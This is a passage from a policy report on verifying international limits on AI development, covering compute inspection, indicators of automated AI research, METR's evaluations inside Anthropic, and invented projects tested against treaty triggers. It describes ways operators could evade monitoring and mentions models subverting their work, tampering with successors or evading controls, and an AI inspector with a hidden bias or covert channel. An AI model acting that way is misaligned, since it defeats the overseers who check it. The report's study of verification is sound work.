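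Inspectors inside the building could use several methods, one of which is to limit the speed of the network between chips. During training, the chips must repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model's parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has two terabytes of adjustments to share at every step. Sharing them takes nearly 11 minutes over a link of 25 gigabits a second, the speed at which the MIRI draft starts to treat separate machines as one cluster. In a run of 100,000 steps, communication alone would take two years. Inference needs little communication between small groups of chips, because each group can hold its own copy of the model and exchange little more than text with the outside. Inspectors could fit slow cables between the groups and let the owner keep serving customers.

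This depends on the training method. If the chips combined their adjustments only once every 500 steps, which some published methods allow, the communication in that example would take a day and a half. Reinforcement learning is also hard to restrict this way, because producing the attempts is inference, which slow cables don't prevent. A small, well-connected group of chips could then make the adjustments. The bandwidth limit is therefore weakest against further training of existing models, where the MIRI draft's own limit is also easiest to evade.

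Another method is to measure a data centre's electricity use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait together while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Power use for inference instead follows customer demand over the day. Operators can hide the training pattern by giving waiting chips unnecessary calculations, and some already smooth their power use to protect the electricity supply. An unusual pattern is therefore a reason to investigate, but a normal one is only weak evidence that no large training run is under way.

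Re-running declared work gives stronger evidence. The operator declares what the chips did, devices on the network record the traffic, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the work on chips they trust. If a fraction *f* of the recorded work is false and the inspectors check *n* random pieces, their chance of catching at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a data centre's reported computing is false, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false report. At Colossus 2, 1 per cent of the computing power is equivalent to 11,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25 hours. Inspectors would therefore need to make those 300 checks every day.

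The method has two technical weaknesses. It can only test recorded work, which is why it needs the network devices, and a repeat may differ slightly from an honest original because chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order. Repeating the work exactly also requires the company's model and its customers' data, which are confidential, so the inspectors' chips would have to be in a place that neither side could copy from.

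The MIRI draft offers a simpler option for supercomputers that run weather forecasts and other scientific simulations, which is to restrict the number formats they can use. These simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI training uses 16 or 8 bits, so the restriction could leave a supercomputer useful to scientists but poorly suited to training AI.

### Mechanisms inside the chip

All of this would be easier if chips recorded their own work. A chip could sign a certificate of that work with a secret key stored in its hardware, or stop working unless inspectors renewed its licence. Far fewer people would then need to enter the building, which both governments would like.

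Many existing chips have security features that new firmware could use to report their location, but this tracking would be unreliable. Owners can decline the update, and Scher and colleagues doubt that the chips would withstand tampering by a state with a laboratory and plenty of time. They regard firmware tracking as a supplement that works mainly against private smugglers. Their proposed treaty would rely at first on inspectors with physical access, and later on tamper-resistant chips that have yet to be developed.

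A secure design would also take years to spread. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip were secure from tomorrow, insecure chips would still make up about 16 per cent of the world's computing capacity after two years and 1 per cent after five. These percentages understate the danger, which depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share, because the old chips would remain until they wore out.

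### What has been tested

Some of these methods have long been used outside AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Cameras, seals and resident inspectors would also suit data centres, where they can show that nobody has moved the chips or that a switched-off cluster has stayed off.

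Methods that examine the computation itself are much less mature. Scher and colleagues call research on AI verification "nascent". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early survey, recommends, among other things, exercises in which experts try to defeat a verification scheme. Passing such a test would justify confidence in a scheme, since a mechanism that works for an honest operator may fail against a dishonest one.

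Proposals usually compensate for unproven methods by combining them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers more than 20 mechanisms in six layers, some on the chip, some attached to it externally and some that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, at least one would catch it 98 per cent of the time. However, layers inside one country are unlikely to fail independently, because a government that can tamper with the chips can probably also intimidate the staff.

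### With and without the rival's consent

| What a government wants to know | From outside | With inspectors and the host's help |
|---|---|---|
| Is a rival building a site for 100,000 chips? | Usually, often more than a year before it opens | Yes, from declarations |
| Does it have hidden clusters of 1,000 or fewer? | Only through spies, informants or luck | Often, from sales records, searches and interviews |
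| How many AI chips does it have? | Roughly; smuggled chips alone could be less than half or more than double the estimate | Fairly well for new chips, less well for old ones |
| Is a known site training a model? | Seldom | Probably, though the methods need testing |
| Has a run passed 10²⁴ FLOP? | No, unless someone leaks it or the developer announces it | Yes at declared sites, if monitoring is continuous |

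A government acting alone could use the construction of a large or fortified data centre as a trigger, but it could not enforce a FLOP limit. This is a serious problem for any version of MAIM whose red line is a compute threshold. Inspectors need a host that wants the agreement to work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly assumes committed support from key decision-makers.

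Governments that don't yet trust each other could begin with what they can check from outside. In an early stage of the MIRI plan, the United States and China exchange the locations and capacities of their data centres every year, and each could compare the other's list with its own satellite images. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 made a similar compromise. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Underground tests were too hard to detect, and the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing there after the treaty.

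## Monitoring automated AI research, capabilities and intent

The MAIM papers have settled on a red line of intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their successors without people. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is training a model still does not know whether a person or an AI is directing the work, because the chips draw the same power either way. A banned capability is just as hard to observe in an unreleased model, and a bid for dominance may consist mainly of its planners' intentions.

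### Indicators of automated research

Most of the evidence about automation is in developers' own records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies and outside research organisations start tracking automation, with government support. The proposed measures include how researchers divide their time, how often an AI subverts the work it is doing, and capital's share of research spending. Several other indicators follow from the plans to stop superintelligence.

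| Indicator | Sign of autonomous research | Why it could mislead | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research computing that AIs direct | AIs choose and launch nearly every experiment | People may still set the overall direction | The developer |
| Human sign-off | Experiments start without anyone's approval | Approval can become a formality | The developer |
| Staff numbers and researchers' time | Researchers leave or change jobs while output grows | Mergers and hiring freezes look similar | The developer; job advertisements give hints |
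| Capital's share of research spending | Spending on chips replaces spending on wages | Buying more chips raises the share anyway | The developer's accountants |
| Pace of new models | Models improve faster without a matching increase in chips | One good idea can have the same effect | Everyone, but only for released models |

Human sign-off looks like the easiest of these to write into a treaty, but it could become a formality as AIs propose more experiments. If a researcher went from approving 20 experiments a day to approving 2,000, each would get about 14 seconds in an eight-hour day, and the records would still show complete human control.

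Spending is just as ambiguous. A company that spends $1 billion on researchers and $9 billion on chips has a capital share of 90 per cent. If it doubles its spending on chips and spends the same on researchers, the share rises to about 95 per cent, even though AIs may be doing no more of the research than before.

The most developed proposal for collecting data comes from the AI Futures Project. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates this with a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. It gives a rough estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, starting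 in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An auditor could enforce such a cap. But the 64 per cent figure would be the same whether people or AIs had chosen the experiments, so these reports are better suited to limiting research than to detecting recursive self-improvement.

None of these indicators has a natural threshold. AIs might write 95 per cent of a company's code, launch 80 per cent of its experiments and suggest 10 per cent of its research directions, with each figure rising every quarter. Whether the company counts as having automated its research depends on which figure is used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the same problem with the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, since nobody has established what value would mean too much risk. Governments could agree on a number, as the test-ban negotiators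 agreed on 150 kilotons. Both sides would then know the threshold, even though it would be arbitrary.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the most thorough public attempt so far to measure this acceleration from inside a company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

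The main measurement was a combined index of test scores. METR estimated that it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If a treaty had set its trigger at twice the historical pace, the two sides could have used the same data to argue about whether Anthropic had reached it.

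A rival government would not even have had the same data. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could explain the gains as a single jump when Mythos appeared. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe.

Surveying staff is easier but less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its staff survey on model use for its small sample, its coarse questions, the way they were framed, and the counting of missing answers as a no. Its more important objection was that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The same objection applies to a red line set at full autonomy.

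Anthropic has its own early warning threshold for automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. They published this on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, and even with Anthropic's help they could not say definitely whether the models had crossed it. Without that help, a foreign government would presumably need longer to reach even this tentative conclusion.

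A twofold speed-up is well short of full autonomy. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects AI to lead the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Todd is right, a government that had treated METR's report as its trigger would have had about a year to act, which a government waiting for full autonomy would lose.

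### Time horizons

Testing the models themselves might give earlier notice. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people and AIs attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the AI's success rate. The curve has the form

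probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the AI works for two hours. It usually finishes much sooner.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

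The models did worse on tasks that required judgement, although they were improving on those too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

At the current pace, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a working month in nine or ten months and to a working year in about 22 months. The curve is no basis for calling either horizon autonomous research, and choosing the working year instead of the working month would delay the trigger by more than a year.

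The measurements are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time is robust, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress. The uncertainty grows when a model can do almost every task in the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

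Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Sceptics doubt that the tests reflect real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from test scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's rate, so a trigger based on test tasks might be met that much earlier than one based on real work. A government that wanted a margin of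 safety could accept the earlier date, but could not honestly describe it as the start of a recursion.

### Choosing the experiments

Autonomous research also requires an AI to decide which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so differences in programming skill would not affect the result. They also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

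If that trend was steady, AI matched the best human attempts three or four months before Opus 5.5, and no notable event marked the change. The result also affects how fast recursive self-improvement could go, because a project that can learn the same things with 43 per cent of the computing power is less likely to run short of chips for its experiments.

TasteVal makes a recursion look closer than METR's judgement tasks do. The two sets of results are compatible because AIs seem to have become very good at choosing experiments on a problem that somebody else has set, while remaining poor at some aspects of deciding which problems matter. So a rival could not cite these scores as proof that people had become unnecessary. Even a perfect score would show only what a model can do. The developer might keep people in charge anyway, or hand its research over to a weaker model and accept more mistakes.

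A threshold for research judgement is unlikely to be precise, because experts disagree about it. For TASTE, a different benchmark with a similar name, Anthropic collected 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research and estimated that researchers agree with its answers 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 48 per cent with little reasoning effort, which is about chance, and 60 per cent with the most, so testing it only at the low setting would have missed the ability.

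Published results also arrive late. METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate each model, skips some models, and publishes a time horizon only once the model is public. By then the developer may have been using the model for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, for instance if a model tampers with its successor.

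### Who controls what outsiders learn

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving a six-person METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

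METR is at least allowed to disclose that it has had to leave something out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them.

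OpenAI allows less. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work as evaluations of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. None of these projects is designed to measure how much of OpenAI's research is done by AIs.

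Publication rules would also be an obstacle. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will study at least one internal-only model but may publish nothing about it. The complete findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Yet internal-only models are the ones most likely to be running recursive self-improvement.

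Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

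A more basic complaint is that evaluators need the company's permission to work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it evaluates, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and suggested that the company may have passed its own warning threshold, which is some evidence that METR is not too friendly. But Gyges is right that METR's authority depends on Anthropic, unlike that of bank examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss.

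The arrangement is even weaker for a rival government. China has no reason to trust an American nonprofit whose access depends on an American company, and the United States would need equivalent access inside Chinese laboratories. Openness can also expose a developer to attack. METR reported publicly that AI was probably accelerating Anthropic's research, and under MAIM such a finding could justify sabotage. A company that refused outside access would give its rivals less to act on. Governments that want openness from developers would have to promise not to treat an honest report as grounds for an attack.

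Reporting laws apply whether or not a developer invites scrutiny. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send it regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The act protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. It also covers models that a company never releases, which is an advantage over public testing. However, the developer writes the assessment, and the act sets no limit on automated research. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so other governments would not normally see them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements the law to influence AI governance elsewhere.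 A treaty could go further by requiring the same summaries to be sent to an international body.

### Interviews with researchers

Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors interview the researchers directly. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to interview. If one interviewer could see 200 people a year, 50 could see 10,000.

Inspectors could use interviews to learn things that records conceal. They might ask a researcher who chose last month's experiments, or when anyone last rejected one that an AI had proposed. If nobody can remember a rejection, human approval has become a formality. Interviewers could also notice that a well-known specialist had stopped attending conferences and that colleagues did not know where the specialist worked.

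A recursion needs few people, which limits what interviews can reveal. Suppose each member of a secret project has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it in a year. The chance that at least one does so is 98 per cent with 200 members, 64 per cent with 50 and 18 per cent with ten. As AIs take over the research, there are fewer potential witnesses, so interviews become less effective as the project gets closer to the red line. This is a strong reason to start interviews while people still do most of the work.

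Witnesses also need to be able to speak freely. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, many scientists would talk to them only with an official or a tape recorder in the room. Whistleblowers take even greater risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear weapons plant in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Scher and colleagues' offer of asylum would help some people, though a researcher with family at home might still keep quiet.

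### AI inspectors

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using AIs as inspectors. An AI could examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was complying. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage over human inspectors, who cannot forget the secrets they have seen, because the operators could erase the AI's memory after each visit.

This would deal with the problem that has limited METR's reports. Anthropic might let an inspector read everything if the inspector could release only a yes or no. An AI could also read logs from thousands of automated researchers, which a human team could not do in a reasonable time.

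Both governments would have to trust the inspector. If one of them had trained it, the other would suspect a hidden bias or a concealed way of sending information back to that government. They could build it together and test it on sample projects, but they would then need to be sure that the host was running the agreed copy and giving it the real records. Someone must also define compliance for the inspector. An AI can check whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP with little judgement. If the rule refers to "fully autonomous research", the inspector has to decide what that means, which people have not settled, and its one-word answer would give the accused state no reasons to dispute.

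Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative, which still seems fair. A sensible first trial would use narrow questions whose answers human inspectors could check.

### Evidence of intent

No test or log can show directly that a state seeks dominance, so analysts have to infer it from behaviour. A piece of behaviour is useful evidence only if a state seeking dominance is more likely to show it than a state that isn't:

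odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability if the state seeks dominance ÷ probability if it does not)

Public declarations are poor evidence of whether a government plans to disarm its rivals. An American executive order of January 2025 made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and China's 2017 AI plan aims for world leadership by 2030. Politicians also use such language about trade and sport. A government with a serious plan to disarm its rivals would have good reason to avoid such language, so its absence would not be reassuring either.

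Budgets are harder to fake, but a company may spend tens of billions of dollars on chips to serve its customers, and a government may subsidise it to create jobs. An analyst can learn more from how a project uses its chips than from how much it spends on them. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example raised the share of its chips used for research from 64 to 90 per cent and turned away paying customers, ordinary commercial motives would no longer explain its behaviour very well. A rival would need the audited disclosures to notice this change.

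When researchers suddenly stop publishing, it can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. The same inference would fail for AI companies today, because they routinely keep their best methods from competitors. Anthropic's redactions, for example, have an ordinary commercial explanation. It would be more informative if university researchers, who normally want to publish, suddenly stopped.

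The historical record on states that refuse inspection is mixed. North Korea turned inspectors away from two suspected nuclear waste sites in 1993 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq obstructed inspectors for much of the 1990s, but after the 2003 invasion the United States found no stockpiles of the weapons it had cited to justify the war.

Refusing inspection is stronger evidence that a state is seeking dominance when innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is seeking dominance, and that such a state would refuse inspection 90 per cent of the time. With no treaty, perhaps 60 per cent of innocent states would also refuse, to protect military and commercial secrets. A refusal would then raise the probability only from 10 to 14 per cent. If a treaty made inspections routine and protected those secrets, so that only 10 per cent of innocent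 states refused, a refusal would raise it to 50 per cent. That would justify sanctions or a demand for an explanation, but an attack would still be as likely to hit an innocent state as one seeking dominance.

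## One AI project measured against every trigger

Tamarack is an invented project, though most of its figures come from real projects. It belongs to an American company that openly wants to build superintelligence, and the Chinese government is watching it. Its data centre holds 500,000 H100-equivalents, a little under half as many as Colossus 2, and draws about 425 megawatts, assuming the same efficiency as Colossus 2. The company trains its main model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as xAI used for Grok 4.

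The share of Tamarack's research done by AIs is harder to choose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, so AIs did about 76 per cent of the work, counted in hours. But people still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tamarack starts with the same AI share and the same reliance on people. Its AIs also write about 80 per cent of its code, which is the figure The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives for Anthropic.

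In tests, Tamarack's model matches GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 78 per cent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. For self-improvement, OpenAI still rated Astra below "High", the lower of its two warning levels.

| Date | What happens at Tamarack |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Work starts on the site |
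| September 2026 | The data centre opens |
| October–November 2026 | The main training run takes 58 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| December 2026 | The company tests the model |
| February 2027 | The model goes on sale |
| June 2027 | AIs choose and run most of the experiments |
| March 2028 | AIs do all the research |
| September 2028 | Superintelligence |

The later dates are guesses. March 2028 is OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, although OpenAI wants people to supervise it. Six months from then to superintelligence is near the short end of the "months to years" that MAIM's defenders expect.

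### Building the data centre

Satellite images would reveal the site within about two months of the first groundwork, 42 months before superintelligence. No later stage gives an outside government as much notice, but few of the plans let it do much about a building. The MIRI draft's rules begin at 16 chips, and Tamarack has about 31,000 times as many. But the draft only requires the owner to register the chips and admit inspectors, so a registered site breaks no rule. Aguirre would require a licence. The MAIM papers object to fortified sites, but this one is an ordinary building above ground.

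Yudkowsky's proposal goes furthest, and would allow an airstrike if Tamarack were in a country outside the agreement.

### Training the model

The training run enters the MIRI draft's monitored band after 1.7 minutes and crosses its ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP after 2.8 hours. It reaches Aguirre's licensing threshold in just over a day. By the end, it has used 500 times the MIRI draft's ban threshold, but only half of Aguirre's cap.

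Inspectors on site would know the size of the run on the first day, 23 months before superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, other members could then presume that the company was aiming at superintelligence and, once milder measures had failed, use force. Without inspectors, Beijing would probably learn it only from outside estimates after the model went on sale, with 19 months left.

The December tests also show that the model can hack at an expert level. Hendrycks and colleagues list this as a critical capability but don't say that it justifies sabotage. The American bill's human-level definition might already cover the model. Beijing would know about the model's hacking ability only if the company announced it or a spy passed on the results.

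### Automating most of the research

When this stage begins depends on how it is measured. At OpenAI, agents overtook people in total working time around June 2026. Measured by working hours, Tamarack would therefore have automated most of its research before its data centre opened. But high-level planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August. The example uses the stricter measure, under which AIs must also choose most of the experiments.

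*A Narrow Path* would ban AIs that improve other AIs, so its trigger has fired by now at the latest. Aguirre's limit on running systems applies too. Suppose Tamarack gives 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the speed Aguirre would allow a single system, to a fleet of AI researchers that read one another's results. Under both plans, a regulator could act through the company's licence, with 15 months left.

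An outside government would see little except faster releases and perhaps fewer job advertisements. Tamarack has not crossed MAIM's recursion red line, because people still do some of the research. But its lead over China is growing. If Tamarack's progress is now five times as fast as China's, a six-month lead becomes three and a half years by March 2028. MAIM's trigger of a large disadvantage would therefore be met some time before the recursion line is crossed, on a date that depends on how large a gap Beijing can tolerate.

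### Automating all of it

In March 2028 the last researcher stops approving experiments, and Tamarack crosses the red line that MAIM's defenders have settled on. Satellite images would not show the change. If Beijing needed 16 weeks to determine that the line had been crossed, as long as METR took over Anthropic's lower threshold, it would have ten weeks left to act. A prepared cyberattack could be carried out in that time, but a long campaign of sabotage might not. If superintelligence followed after three months, as in *AI 2027*, Beijing's finding would come three weeks too late.

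The red line also needs a minimum size. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on an AI safety problem that people had given them. This might count as "fully autonomous research", but nobody would bomb a data centre to stop a project that small.

The 2025 statement supplies no line at any of these stages, because the only event it identifies is superintelligence itself.

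The triggers that match the danger least closely tend to fire first. They are easy to see but cover much besides superintelligence, and companies have already far exceeded them. Colossus 2 has nearly 70,000 times as many chips as the MIRI draft's cluster threshold. Astra's training run was probably close to a thousand times the size at which the draft would ban training. A government that adopted these limits now would get no warning from them, because it would first have to stop work already under way.

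### A small project with a better method

Sedge, also invented, is a secret team of 12 people who have found a much better way to train models. They download an open model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and spend six and a half days improving it on 16 H100s. The result is as capable as Tamarack's model.

None of the compute limits applies. Sixteen H100s are legal without registration, and the run uses just under the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring starts. Aguirre would add the downloaded model's computation to the total, but the total would still be below his licensing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti's 2023 treaty counts only 32-bit operations, and Sedge uses 8-bit ones.

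A project like Sedge would need an extraordinary discovery today. Even by Aguirre's count, it uses 125 times less computation than Tamarack. The average estimate of the transformer's saving was only 7.2-fold. But at the drafters' rate of improvement, ordinary progress would close the gap in about four and a half years.

The research ban in the MIRI draft does cover the new method, but it can be enforced only if someone outside the project learns of the work. If each of the 12 people has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the project in a year, as the previous section assumed, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 22 per cent. The capability triggers also apply, but no outsider knows that there is a model to test.

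Sedge's hacking is dangerous as soon as its model works. Its AI research is less dangerous, because experiments also need chips and Sedge has only one for every 12,500 that Tamarack gives to its AI researchers. Limits on clusters would therefore not prevent the hacking, but they would still slow recursive self-improvement, unless Sedge used its model to break into other people's data centres and run the research there.

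### A data centre full of customers

Bracken, the third invented project, has the same building, chips and power supply as Tamarack, but uses all of them to answer ordinary customers' questions with existing models. During construction, the two would look the same in satellite images. The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, about 22 million H100-equivalents, would fill 44 sites of this size. If one were Tamarack and the rest were like Bracken, a trigger based on size alone would raise 43 false alarms and one true one. Each false alarm would lead to an inspection under the MIRI draft, and possibly an airstrike under Yudkowsky's proposal.

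The training bans and the recursion line are, correctly, not triggered. A line based on capability is crossed if Bracken serves a model like Astra, however harmless its customers are. Aguirre's speed limit is a borderline case because copies that answer different customers don't need to share results, but they run on connected machines, and he counts connected networks as one system.

Bracken could also quickly switch all its chips to training, and it would then pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 34 minutes. Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors there for that reason, even though Bracken has done nothing wrong.

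### The triggers compared

The rows follow the order in which Tamarack sets off the triggers. The last five triggers never fire or have no predictable date. Warning time runs to September 2028.

| Trigger | Can a project avoid it? | Can an outside government see it? | Is the line clear? | Warning time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large cluster (Yudkowsky) | Yes, as Sedge does | Yes | No size given | 42 months | Nearly every large site |
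| Refusing inspection (MAIM) | Only by admitting inspectors | Yes | Yes | 24 months, if a rival asks when the site opens | Many, unless inspections are routine |
| Unregistered cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It*) | Yes, as Sedge does | Large sites only | Yes | 24 months, if Tamarack fails to register | Forgetful universities |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It*, Miotti) | Yes, with better algorithms | Not before release | Yes | 23 months with inspectors, 19 without | Most new leading models |
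| Restricted research or unlisted methods (MIRI) | Only in secret | Only through informants | Partly | 23 months with inspectors | Harmless new methods |
| Dangerous or human-level abilities (*Superintelligence Strategy*, the bills) | Yes, by not testing | Only if the developer reveals them | No | 21 months, if the developer announces them at once | Products already on sale |
| AIs that improve AIs (*A Narrow Path*) | Hardly | Seldom | No | 15 months or more | Much ordinary AI development |
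| One system above 10²⁰ FLOP a second (Aguirre) | Yes, by splitting up the fleet | No | Mostly | 15 months with inspectors | Possibly Bracken |
| A large lead (MAIM) | Yes, if both sides race | Roughly | No | 6 to 15 months | A rival's bad year |
| Fully autonomous research (MAIM) | Yes, by keeping a few people involved | No | Only in extreme cases | About ten weeks | Few, if the fleet must be huge |
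| Superintelligence itself (2025 statement) | No | Perhaps not | Partly | None | Few |
| A bid for monopoly, or a high risk of losing control (MAIM) | Not in principle | No | No | Depends on the rival's suspicions | Potentially many |
| Fortified data centre (MAIM) | Yes, as Tamarack does | Usually | Mostly | Never fires | Military bunkers |
| Government-run project (MAIM) | Yes, by using a company | Often | Partly | Never fires | Other state AI projects |
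| Training above 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre) | Yes, as Tamarack does | Not before release | Yes | Never fires | Few at present |
| A serious AI accident (RAND scenario) | Yes, by luck or concealment | Usually | Partly | Unknown, possibly none | Accidents with simple causes |

### Astra and the "critical" line

Something like Tamarack's hacking result happened on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

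OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, so outsiders learned of it within a day. OpenAI did not conclude that the model met the definition until 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for a firm finding therefore gained 25 days, and a treaty could use the same wording.

The firm finding could still be disputed. According to the OpenAI system card, the company's experts watched Astra take 29 hours to break out of a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to break out of the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A government that had only Irregular's results might have decided that Astra did not meet the trigger.

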